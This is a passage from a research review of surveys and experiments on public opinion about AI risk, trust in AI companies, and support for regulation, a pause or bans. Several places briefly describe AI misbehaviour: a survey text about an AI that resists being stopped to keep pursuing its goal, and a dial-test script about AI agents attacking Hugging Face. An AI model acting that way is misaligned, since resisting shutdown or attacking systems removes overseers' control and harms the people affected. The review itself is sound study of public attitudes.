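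Some readers found the passages unconvincing. One complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another objected to naive extrapolation from a graph. The passages also covered AI risk broadly, so the experiment provides little evidence about how these experts would respond to an explanation of exactly why an off switch might fail.

### Trust, perceived risk and support for a slowdown

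The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, surveyed 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023 about much stricter policies. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed the responses. The survey measured support for slowing down AI development and for banning AI smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train such AI, and sentient AI. The first two bans are clearly safety policies, but people might support the third for moral reasons.

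Bullock and colleagues measured trust in the AI industry by averaging answers to three questions: how much respondents trusted AI companies, whether the creators of language models put safety over profits, and whether the creators of an AI can control all its current and future versions. The question about control comes close to the view that AI is a controllable tool. Its average was probably about 3.4, where 1 means "no", 4 "not sure" and 7 "yes", so more people doubted that creators have such control than believed it. The published table gives 4.84, but that figure doesn't fit the average of the three answers and is identical to the one for a question about government.

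People who trusted the industry more were less supportive of a slowdown and of the bans. Among people with similar demographics, politics, and trust in government and AI technology, those who trusted the industry 1.8 points more supported a slowdown about 0.4 points less and the bans 0.2 points less, all on seven-point scales. People who trusted the government to regulate AI were more supportive of both.

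Perceived risk predicted policy support more strongly than any kind of trust did. Bullock and colleagues measured it by asking respondents whether AI is likely to cause human extinction and whether it may harm them, other Americans or future generations. Respondents who scored 1.6 points higher on perceived risk scored about 0.8 points higher on support for a slowdown and 1 point higher on support for the bans. Once the analysis included perceived risk, the link between industry trust and support for a slowdown fell by about half, and the link between industry trust and support for the bans disappeared.

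One possible explanation is that people who trust companies to control AI see less danger, and so less need for a ban. But Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test causation. Their measures also overlap, because someone who says that AI is likely to cause extinction and then supports banning AI smarter than humans is partly expressing the same opinion twice. Only one of the three questions about industry trust concerns control, so the result may reflect distrust of companies' motives. A person can believe that a company can switch off its AI but doubt that it would if doing so cost money.

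In a larger and more recent survey, people who saw AI as a risk agreed more strongly that "AI requires regulation", but trust in technology companies made no significant difference. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Trust may matter more for bans and slowdowns than for regulation in general. Support may also depend on whether people believe companies control AI, rather than on general confidence in the companies.

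Lundgren and Tallberg also asked respondents to choose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Proposals were 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen when they aimed at people's safety rather than innovation. The preference for safety was stronger among people who considered AI risky or its consequences for society unpredictable. These beliefs are quite different from the agent view, because an obedient tool can also have unpredictable consequences.

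### Do people who know more about AI want more regulation?

If opposition came mainly from misperception, people who know more about AI should generally be more supportive of regulation. In the seven-country survey, Lundgren and Tallberg asked three factual questions, whose correct answers were face recognition, the AI company Anthropic and deepfakes. People who answered all three correctly were more supportive of regulation, though Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned this analysis in advance. None of the questions tested whether people understand how controllable AI is, so they may mainly have identified people who follow technology news.

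By contrast, students with AI training supported government regulation almost exactly as much as the public did, although they were much more enthusiastic about using AI, by 1.17 points on a five-point scale. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023) report this in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, which compared 3,524 American adults with 425 students who had just taken a graduate AI course in an online master's programme. Most of the students worked in technology, but only about 12% worked directly in AI. The surveys took place in April and May 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

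That equality is surprising. The students were younger, richer, more liberal and more urban than the public, and nearly all did analytical work. Among the public, people with these characteristics tended to support government regulation more, so the students would be expected to support it more than the public did. Their support may have been reduced by technical knowledge, as Mueller's argument would predict, or by working in an industry that regulation might restrict.

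In Sweden, people who felt well informed mainly expected AI to matter more. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, surveyed 1,026 people in 2024, and 34% expected superintelligent machines beyond human control. A statistical model divided the respondents into three groups:

- Optimists (47%) expected benefits and little harm. Only 11% of them expected uncontrollable AI.
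- Ambivalents (42%) expected medical advances but also serious harm. In this group, 65% expected uncontrollable AI.
- Sceptics (11%) mostly expected neither great benefits nor great harm.

People who rated their knowledge of AI as good were more likely to be optimists than sceptics. But self-rated knowledge did not clearly distinguish optimists from ambivalents, who were far more worried about control. Fors Connolly and colleagues did not ask about policy, and people may misjudge how much they know.

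These results are easier to reconcile if "knowledge of AI" covers several kinds of knowledge. The most concerned experts in Field's survey knew more about safety research but slightly less about machine learning. Learning how to train a model may therefore affect someone's view of AI risk differently from reading about instrumental convergence.

### Why these links do not show that correction would work

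People may read about AI safety because they are already concerned, rather than become concerned by reading about it. Similarly, people who can name many birds are probably more likely to support protecting wetlands, but mainly because people who love birds learn their names. Someone who worries about losing control of AI has a reason to read about scalable oversight, and may even make a career of it. Teaching the term to someone who isn't worried might not make them any more concerned.

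People who know about AI safety can be much more likely to support a pause than people who don't, even if learning about it has no effect on their views. Suppose 200 people in a town of 1,000 worry about AI, and 90% of them support a pause, compared with 60% of everyone else. Half of the worried people and a tenth of the others read a book on AI safety, and it changes nobody's mind. A survey would still find 77% support among readers and 64% among non-readers, a 13-point gap, but giving everyone the book would not raise support.

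German data suggest that interest in AI does drive some kinds of knowledge about it. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analysed a telephone survey of 1,506 people from June 2023. Awareness of the European Union's planned AI rules depended mainly on people's interest in AI and whether they looked for information about it. Support for legal requirements depended instead on political orientation and on whether people thought the planned rules were adequate. The direction of influence is partly an assumption, because the model excluded the possibility that opinions about AI affect people's politics.

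Values may also shape both what people believe about AI and which policies they support. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues measured four: individualism, egalitarianism, aversion to risk and scepticism about technology. Their full model explained 20% of the variation in support for government regulation. Removing values reduced this to 8%, but removing perceived benefits reduced it only to 19%, so beliefs about AI's benefits added little to the model's predictions. Older and more conservative people, for example, were less keen on both using AI and having the government regulate it. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues caution that models with different causal assumptions could fit the same data.

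A person who dislikes government intervention might therefore both trust companies to control AI and oppose licensing, without the first view causing the second.

Unmeasured factors can also make correction look less effective than it is. For example, people who work in technology may know more about AI but also have more to lose from a pause. If their knowledge raises their support and their jobs lower it, the two effects could cancel out, and a survey would find no link between knowledge and support. To separate these explanations, researchers need to randomly choose who receives the information, as Field did, but include far more people and ask about policy.

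## Does learning about the dangers of AI change support for regulation or a pause?

A short warning about AI can raise support for halting it. In a 2024 experiment, three paragraphs about faked campaign videos raised the share of Americans who wanted to stop powerful AI from 29% to 38%. The text described politicians misusing AI that did exactly what they asked, so it gave readers no reason to doubt that people can control AI. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether correcting that belief would also raise support.

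A warning about AI can change a person's fear, factual beliefs about how well people can control AI, or views about policy, and any of these can change without the others. A parent who reads that fraudsters clone children's voices may become more afraid but still think that anyone can switch AI off. Someone who learns that nobody can recall the downloaded copies of a published model may stay calm. Someone who has been afraid for years may start to support mandatory testing only after hearing that governments could require it.

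### A warning about faked campaign videos

Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke ran the best-designed of these experiments, reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2025). In June 2024 they surveyed 1,985 Americans from an online panel, using quotas to make the sample resemble the population. They registered their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance, and randomly assigned people to four groups of about 497. The control group read nothing. The second group read that candidates of all parties use AI to make videos of opponents saying or doing things they never did. The third read about using AI to personalise messages to voters, and the fourth about using it to draft emails, speeches and policy documents.

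Everyone then answered the same questions, including whether there should be an immediate ban, for now, on developing, training and using powerful AI. The table shows the answers to this question and two ratings on seven-point scales. Jungherr and colleagues compared every other group with the people who read about deception, so most of the differences from the control group below come from subtracting one published result from another.

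| What people read | Worry about AI in campaigns | Support for limits on AI in campaigns | Want powerful AI stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control group) | – | – | 29% |
| Deceptive videos | +0.74 | +0.61 | 38% |
| Personalised messages | −0.55 | −0.53 | about 31% |
| Drafting and office work | −0.61 | −0.51 | about 32% |

The text about deception raised support for a stop by 9 percentage points, with a margin of error of 6 points. Afterwards, 75% of the people given the text correctly identified its topic. If it had no effect on the other 25%, it raised support among those who answered correctly by about 12 points.

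The effect on support for regulation in general was less certain. Jungherr and colleagues averaged agreement with three statements: that powerful AI should be stopped for now, that it should be allowed only under strict government supervision, and that societies are better off without it. The text raised this average by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, narrowly missing the usual threshold for statistical significance. According to the paper's abstract, deceptive uses of AI increase support for stricter regulation. The results support this well for rules on AI in campaigns and for stopping powerful AI for now, but not for the broader measure.

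Worry and policy views also did not always change together in this experiment. People who read about ordinary uses of AI became less worried about AI in campaigns than the control group, and less supportive of limiting its use there, but they were no less likely to want powerful AI stopped. If support for a stop had fallen in proportion to worry, only about 22% of them would have wanted one, instead of 31% or 32%. Perhaps any text about AI brings its dangers to mind and cancels out some of the reassurance. The deception text may also have worked through something other than worry about elections, for instance by making AI companies or politicians seem less trustworthy.

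Only 29% of the control group supported the stop, while about two thirds of Americans support a pause in polls. But the stop was a much harsher policy. It would forbid people to use powerful AI as well as to develop it, with no stated condition for lifting the ban, whereas the pause in the Future of Life Institute's survey would last only until AI is proven safe. Because fewer people supported the stop to begin with, support had far more room to rise. The warning persuaded, on balance, about one in eight of the people who would otherwise have rejected the stop. If a warning persuaded the same share of those who don't yet support the milder pause, support would rise by less than 5 points.

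The closest measure of whether the text changed beliefs about controlling AI combined two statements, that AI makes it harder to make well-informed decisions and that "we risk losing control over our lives" as it takes over decision-making. Agreement rose by 0.28 points. This may not reflect a change in beliefs about controlling AI, since someone who thinks other people use AI to manipulate voters could agree with both statements and still believe that any AI system can be switched off.

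Given the effect they found, Jungherr and colleagues fear that politicians' misuse of AI will build support for sweeping bans, which could slow useful innovation without reducing risk much. They recommend rules aimed at harmful uses instead. Someone who wants a pause to prevent loss of control might welcome the extra support, but it would come from people concerned about a different problem, who might be satisfied with a law against deceptive campaign videos.

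### Who responded

A few days later, Jungherr and colleagues ran a second experiment on 4,451 people, split about evenly among Democrats, Republicans and independents. They did not try to make these samples representative. Each person read about deceptive videos by Republican candidates, read the same text about Democratic candidates, or read nothing.

| Group | Want powerful AI stopped (control group) | Change after text about Republicans | Change after text about Democrats |
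|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 28% | +12 points | +7 points |
| Independents | about 34% | +4 points | +3 points |
| Republicans | 39% | 0 points | +5 points |

The independents' 34% follows from the average for their whole sample and the two changes. Only the Democrats' changes were statistically significant. The six changes average about 5 points, a more cautious estimate of such a text's effect than the 9 points in the first experiment.

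Before reading anything, Republicans were more willing than Democrats to stop AI, and reading about Republican deception only brought Democrats up to the Republicans' starting level. Republicans moved less, but a ceiling effect can't explain this, since 61% of their control group were not already willing to stop AI. Supporters of both parties seem to have reacted more to the other side's misconduct than to their own side's, as one would expect if loyalty affects how people weigh evidence. However, the difference within each party could be due to chance.

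When asked whether regulation should focus on safety or innovation, Democrats who read about Republican deception moved 0.28 points towards safety on a seven-point scale, while Republicans who read the same text moved 0.27 points towards innovation. The paper's table lists the Republicans' shift as support for the prediction that readers would put safety first, apparently by mistake, because the sign is the opposite of the Democrats'. The paper reports so many comparisons that this one result may be due to chance. Still, a campaign that illustrates the dangers of AI with one party's misdeeds risks losing support among that party's voters.

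### Shorter and longer warnings

Before chatbots became popular, a single sentence about AI barely changed support for developing it. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested this in a nationally representative online survey in the United States. Some respondents read that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems, and others read that it could disrupt lives and even end humanity. Some also saw pictures of digital assistants, household robots or frightening AIs from films. Support for developing AI was 58% among people who read neither sentence, 59% after the hopeful one and 55% after the alarming one. The 3-point drop isn't negligible for a sentence that takes a few seconds to read. But people can support both developing AI and regulating it strictly, so these figures don't show whether either sentence changed support for safety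 policy.

Reading longer descriptions of AI's possible problems did little to raise concern in a more recent experiment. Travis M.'s *Study Report*, published by the website Clearer Thinking, describes a survey of 403 Americans in October 2025. Everyone read one-sentence definitions of 16 possible problems, from job losses to superintelligence, and rated their concern about each from 0 to 4. A randomly chosen half also read longer descriptions with examples. Their average concern was 0.14 points higher than the other half's, a difference that could be due to chance.

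The experiment was too small to support Travis M.'s conclusion that the extra information made no difference. If people's average scores typically varied by about 0.8 points around the mean, which is plausible, a study with 200 people per group would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.22 points or more. There was also no group that read nothing, and even the short definition of superintelligence mentioned an AI with the power to shape civilisation in harmful ways, so the experiment tested only the effect of adding detail to a warning. Many respondents were also concerned from the start, with a median of 2.63 on the 0-to-4 scale, which left less room for an increase.

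The longer description of superintelligence did challenge the belief that people can always switch AI off. In it, an AI told to make as much money as possible also tries to prevent anyone from stopping it, and nobody knows how to design AI that people can perfectly control. This is a one-sided argument for the agent view, which experts dispute. The 0.14-point figure is an average over all 16 problems, most of which have nothing to do with loss of control, so it could hide a real shift on superintelligence. The survey did not measure beliefs about control or support for any policy.

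In a 2025 study, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich concluded that, contrary to a common objection, warnings about extinction do not distract people from harm AI is already doing, according to the AlphaGalileo press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of attention to present problems. People also found the present problems more alarming, which fits the Clearer Thinking survey, where misinformation ranked first and superintelligence thirteenth.

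### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the most striking change in opinion, but it had no control group. It compares attendees' views before and after an event at Harvard University on March 11, 2026, where Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In that book, he and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that superintelligence would cause human extinction. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then took questions from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, for about 35 minutes and from the audience for another 13.

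About 180 people came, of whom 129 answered the survey beforehand and 113 afterwards. Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89 people. These people estimated the probability that future AI would cause extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Their median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

That figure overstates the change. Respondents chose from seven ranges, and 50% and 70% are the midpoints of neighbouring ones (40–60% and 60–80%), so the median jumps 20 points once enough people near the middle move up one range. The mean rose only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer twice, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

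Agreement with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, a difference of two people. Because 93% agreed before Soares spoke, the share could rise by at most 7 points. The share who agreed strongly rose more, from 73% to 85%. The survey had no questions about regulation or a pause.

People who knew less about the subject changed their estimates more:

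| Earlier familiarity with arguments about AI risk | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The remaining person had heard nothing about the subject. People who have already read the arguments learn less from hearing them again, which may explain the pattern. But Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. After hearing an hour of new arguments, people may have decided that they had known only "a little" before, especially if they found the talk persuasive. The 20% of experts who moved down are two people, too few to show that expertise makes people resist the argument.

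Self-selection affects the results in two ways. First, the audience was far more worried than most people from the start. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%, and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey agreed that extinction risk should be a global priority. So the 70% and the 96% describe only the people who came. Second, people who give up an evening to hear an argument, including the newcomers in the table, may be more open to it than people who would never attend. The same talk might have no effect on people who think the subject is silly, or might annoy them.

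The rise is too consistent to be chance, but without a control group, the study can't show that the talk's arguments caused all of it. Some people may have given a higher estimate the second time because they were in a sympathetic crowd or could guess what the speaker hoped to see. The survey was anonymous, which reduced that pressure but did not remove it. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If the unconvinced were more likely to leave early or ignore the second one, those who answered both would look more persuaded than the audience as a whole. Soares and Kestin were also studying their own event.

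The organisers could have solved much of this by admitting applicants at random. If 300 people had applied for 150 seats, the organisers could have drawn lots and sent all 300 the same survey the day after the event. A difference between those admitted and those turned away would then be an effect of attending, though the finding would apply only to people who wanted to attend.

### Which messages campaigners find persuasive

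Advocates often test messages to learn which warning to use, and these tests are better at ranking warnings than at showing whether any of them works. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Respondents saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. They did this 15 times, so each person saw each message about three times. This method, called MaxDiff, forces people to choose between messages, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they might call everything important.

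Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk scored lowest. The authors, who work for organisations concerned with AI policy and for a campaign agency, conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public. They suggest this is because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and take little interest in dangers they can't relate to their own lives. They did not examine any of these explanations in the message test.

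The ranking also can't show that warnings about existential risk fail. Suppose that, compared with no message, one about jobs raised support for regulation by 8 points, one about children by 7 and one about extinction by 5. Respondents who judged the messages accurately would rank extinction last, even though it worked. They would give the same ranking if the effects were 3, 1 and −2 points. Only a control group could distinguish these cases, and Trippenbach and colleagues didn't have one. People also sometimes misjudge what persuades them.

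Three messages are also weak evidence about a whole theme. The mental-health theme scored badly mainly because of one message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average was neutral. The abstract's claim that existential risk did worst "across all demographics" is overstated. In the detailed results, it came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

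Trippenbach and colleagues, though, wanted people to sign petitions or contact representatives rather than just agree. They accept that most of the public already favours strong regulation, and their advice instead addresses the low priority voters give to AI, which may matter more in practice than a few extra points of support. Evidence on priority is also mixed, because people in their focus groups cared about jobs but rarely saw losing one as a political matter, and thought it was up to them to retrain.

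In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious tested a longer case for regulation on separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each passage. The first script, in July, cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced the warnings with the story of how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which most participants had not heard about. Catastrophic risk then seemed much more plausible to them.

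This suggests that a real case persuades better than a famous name, but Engagious also changed other parts of the script. For example, it acknowledged that the risk sounds like science fiction and dropped the argument that AI makes people dumber. The firm gives no figures and had no control group, and different people may have attended the two rounds.

One of its findings bears directly on the claim that misperception causes opposition. In the first round, participants supported six specific policies, including government testing, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" in every company, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risk. Conservatives distrusted "more regulation" as an idea but were more receptive to particular rules. If the same is true of the public, people need not fear AI, or adopt the agent view, before they support safety policy. Explaining what a rule would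 require might then win over more opponents than explaining what AI might do.

### Correcting the belief that people can always switch AI off

None of these studies changed people's beliefs about whether AI can be controlled and then measured their support for a policy. Jungherr and colleagues measured policy views, but their text was about human deception. The Clearer Thinking survey included a text about control but no question about policy. The Harvard estimate of extinction or disempowerment is closer to a belief about control, but someone might expect catastrophe because companies will use AI recklessly rather than because AI will escape control. In a small reading experiment, Field asked AI experts about off switches but not about policy.

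A better experiment could start with the mistaken belief that developers can switch off every copy of their models even after publishing the parameters. Researchers would first ask participants what they believe and which policies they support, then randomly split them into three equal groups. One group would read a correction, another would read about the best methods for keeping AI under control, such as monitoring and limited permissions, and the third would read about something unrelated. Everyone would then answer questions about control, fear, a pause and mandatory testing.

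If the first text changed beliefs but not policy views, the error was not what kept people from supporting the policy. If it changed policy views but not beliefs, it may have reminded people of danger, as the text about campaign videos perhaps did. The second text is equally important because critics such as Milton Mueller expect accurate information to calm people down. If it lowered support for a pause but not for testing, the result would be informative for both these critics and supporters of AI safety policy.

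### Counterarguments and the passage of time

In real debates people hear replies to warnings, but few of these studies included any. Kestin raised objections with Soares, including that language models learn from human writing and may therefore understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. Estimates still rose, but everyone in the room heard both the case and the objections, so we can't tell how much further the case alone would have moved them. Soares also got to answer each objection, and an opponent with equal time would have pressed the objections harder.

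Engagious also tested an opposing script, with promises of longer lives, more food, a stronger economy and endlessly patient tutors for children. Participants believed little of it, and the firm calls many of the arguments weak. The arguments were about the benefits of AI, so the script did not test the claims that people can keep AI under control or that a pause would leave the United States behind China. Some of the conservative men worried that nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated itself, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement.

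The campaign experiment provides the best evidence that reassurance can reduce support for regulation. People who read about ordinary uses of AI became about half a point less supportive of limits on AI in campaigns, a change nearly as large as the increase among people who read about deception. People who hear about both may end up roughly where they began, at least on rules for AI in campaigns.

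These studies don't show how long the effects last, because they all measured opinion in the same sitting as the warning or within minutes of it. People who have just read about faked videos still have them in mind when asked about stopping AI. A month later, they may have forgotten the text, or they may have seen a faked video and become surer of their answer. Learning a new fact, such as that nobody can recall a model once it has been downloaded, might have a longer effect than alarm does, though this is a guess.

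Testing whether the 9-point effect on support for a stop lasts would take a large sample. If half of it faded within a month, researchers would need about 1,700 people per group in the second survey to reliably detect the remaining 4.5 points. If only 70% of respondents came back, they would have to recruit roughly 2,500 per group at the start, five times as many as Jungherr and colleagues had.

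## Does learning how capable AI is, or how fast it is advancing, change policy views?

Forecasts that AI will replace workers have made people slightly more worried but have not changed which policies they support. Texts about AI's economic or environmental effects have changed some policy views a little, and favourable texts can reduce support for regulation. Researchers in this area have mostly asked about retraining, welfare and energy. None have asked in their experiments about a pause, licences or mandatory testing, so the evidence on AI safety policy is indirect.

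### Forecasts for 2026, 2030 and 2060

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults to test whether people find automation more alarming when it is predicted to come sooner (UC Merced, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, 2025). Three randomly assigned groups read that experts expected advances in machine learning and robotics to replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. One group read that this "transformative AI" would arrive in 2026, the second that it would arrive in 2030, and the third in 2060. A control group read no forecast.

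Everyone then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's jobs, and rated how worried they were about losing work. They also gave their views on policies including a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), limits on automation and public money for retraining.

Forecasts with nearer dates generally made people no more concerned and no more supportive of any of these three policies, according to the study's abstract, which UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reproduces. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a forecast, they found more concern about unemployment caused by technology than in the control group, but no difference in policy preferences. People who read a forecast also expected automation to replace jobs somewhat sooner, but not by a meaningful amount.

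Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found it more credible than a claim of imminent disruption, though they did not test this. The result doesn't show that the 2060 text worked better than the 2026 text, because two effects of nearly the same size can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold.

If the four groups were equal in size, each had 610 people, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 8 percentage points on a yes-or-no question. The experiment would therefore probably have detected a 9-point effect, which is how much a text about faked campaign videos raised support for stopping powerful AI. It could easily have missed an effect of 3 or 4 points.

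The type of policy matters as much as the numbers. Retraining and a basic income help people who lose their jobs, but they don't prevent an AI system from causing a catastrophe. Limits on automation are closer to safety policy, but someone may want them only to protect wages. A nurse who learns that AI could replace her by 2030 might start looking at other careers and still have no opinion on whether developers should test their models for dangerous abilities.

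### Does a risk that feels closer change policy views?

Menon and Zhang drew on construal level theory, a psychological theory that people picture distant events in abstract terms and near ones in concrete detail. Someone who hears that a river may flood the town in 2060 thinks of "climate risk", while someone who hears that it may flood next week thinks of carrying the sofa upstairs. An event can also feel distant because it happens far away, affects strangers, or seems unlikely.

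Under the theory, a forecast that AI will take jobs by 2026 should make job loss feel more concrete than a forecast for 2060, and so raise worry and perhaps support for government help. But a very early date can also make the event seem less likely. A teacher who reads in March 2024 that AI will replace teachers by 2026 may dismiss the idea, and the event then feels as distant as before. Menon and Zhang changed the date without holding the forecast's credibility constant, so their result is weak evidence against the theory.

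A different method does make risks feel closer. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), participants described their circumstances to an AI system, which then helped them write a story about how an event would affect their lives. The story in one experiment, with 1,007 participants, was about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist after cuts to science funding. In the other, with 894 participants, it was about a cyberattack on satellites. Neither experiment concerned AI policy. Some participants instead read an expert-written story on the same issue, and others used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

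Writing a personal story made the risk feel closer than reading the expert's story did, by 0.36 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary) for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. Policy attitudes changed by 0.16 standard deviations for science funding and 0.54 for satellites. The satellite change would move an average person past about 70% of those who read the expert's story, and the science funding change would move them past about 56%.

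Two risks can feel equally close and still affect policy views very differently. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected satellite security to produce the larger change because it divides people less. They also switched to more detailed policy questions for the satellite experiment, which may explain part of the gap. In the science experiment, the change in attitudes came almost entirely from people who had known little about science funding. Most people have thought little about losing control of an AI system, so a personal story about it might work as well as the one about satellites, but nobody has yet tested one.

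### Politicians' statements about AI and jobs

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. The survey began with factual questions and offered a small payment for correct answers. Only 24% knew that language models work by prediction. The other options were a predefined set of rules and a form of intelligence that replicates the human brain, so random guessing would have been right a third of the time. About 12% guessed the number of industrial robots per 1,000 workers in their country to within five, and most people guessed too high.

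Most people (66%) expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, while 24% expected it to increase them.

Battiston and colleagues then randomly assigned people to read one of three statements by an invented politician or no statement. In the optimistic statement, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI and automation. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the balanced one, the politician called the future uncertain, mentioned both possibilities and promised both kinds of policy. Readers had to answer questions about their statement correctly before continuing, but they could reread it.

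Afterwards, all participants said whether politicians should intervene on AI and automation, and gave two reasons. They also chose any policies they liked from a list of nine, and said whether they would sign a petition. The table shows the percentage-point differences from the group that read nothing.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Give job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
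|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | +0.8 (could be chance) |

These effects don't show what happens when people learn facts about AI. The statements were political arguments with promises attached, and Battiston and colleagues asked about knowledge and expected job losses only before people read them, so we can't tell whether the statements changed those beliefs. They did ask afterwards how likely people thought they were to lose their own job to technology, and the answers did not differ significantly between the groups. The pessimistic statement may have reminded people of job losses as a reason for intervention without making them expect more losses.

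"Intervene" is also vague, because a government that subsidises AI intervenes as much as one that restricts it. The list of policies is more informative, and the statements had less effect on people's answers to it. The list included stronger regulation of AI and social media, which Battiston and colleagues combined with breaking up technology monopolies to measure support for constraints on big tech. In the American sample, this support rose by 2.5 points after the optimistic statement, 5.6 after the balanced one and 3.0 after the pessimistic one. Only the 5.6-point rise was clearly larger than chance would produce. If pessimism about AI had caused the increase, the pessimistic statement should have had the largest effect. Reading anything about the subject may have prompted people to select more policies.

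The statements made more difference when a policy closely matched what the politician had promised. People who read the pessimistic statement were more supportive of a robot tax than those who read the optimistic one. The optimistic statement raised support for innovation tax credits by 3.3 points, and the balanced statement raised it by 3.6 points.

The statements mainly affected people who had expected the opposite. Only people who were already pessimistic became less likely to want intervention after the optimistic statement, and mostly optimists raised job losses after the pessimistic one. How little people knew about AI did not significantly affect their responses.

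Results also varied more between countries than the paper suggests by calling them "similar". The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 10.8 points in Italy but only 2.7 in Germany. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance in a single comparison.

About two months later, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the same people again and found no remaining differences in policy views. A sample of that size could reliably detect only an effect of about 7 points on demand for intervention, so an effect of a few points may have remained. The researchers suggest that the original effect came from bringing the subject to mind, and that such effects fade faster than those of new information. Between the surveys, Americans had also elected a president and the German government had collapsed.

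### Favourable information can reduce support for regulation

Much of the information about AI's capabilities is good news. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans on one narrow subject, AI's effect on the environment. Some participants read that AI could cut the energy used by American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% in combination with other policies. Others read that using AI for every Google search would consume as much electricity as Ireland, and a control group read nothing.

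The table shows the changes compared with the control group, on scales from −100 to 100. HVAC means heating, ventilation and air conditioning.

| Text | Belief that AI helps the environment | Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | Support for subsidising HVAC systems that use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | +20.5 | −4.2 | +15.4 |
| Unfavourable | −29.4 | +5.4 | −6.3 |

The evidence that favourable messages lowered support for regulation, as the abstract reports, is suggestive rather than firm. Support fell by 4.2 points, but if the text had no effect, chance would still produce a fall at least that large about 7% of the time, just above the usual 5% limit. Brodeur and colleagues attributed the information to either a scientist or a news article, and only the news version lowered support significantly, by 6 points. The evidence that the unfavourable text raised support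 is stronger, with a corresponding probability of 2.7%. Both probabilities come from one-sided tests, which count only changes in the direction that the researchers predicted in advance. The more common two-sided test would double them, putting even the result for the unfavourable text just above the 5% limit.

Support for regulation also changed by only about 2 points for every 10-point change in beliefs about the environment, whereas the favourable text raised support for the subsidies by about 7.5 points for every 10-point change. This makes sense because the text was about saving energy in buildings, which the subsidies would pay for. Someone can learn that AI saves energy in offices and still want AI companies to follow environmental rules.

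Using AI may also make people less keen on restricting it. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) studied 1,041 working-age adults in Britain in July 2023. All of them had ChatGPT accounts, though most rarely used them. Participants improved an email about a workplace dispute, judged how persuasive two texts were and answered questions about a difficult passage. The researchers asked a randomly chosen half to use ChatGPT and told the others not to.

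People who had used ChatGPT were 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to agree that AI seriously threatens humanity or that the government should limit some forms of AI. They did not think their own jobs were at greater risk, and nearly all found ChatGPT useful. They were also more supportive of government retraining programmes. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that people expected AI to benefit them personally but worried about its effect on others.

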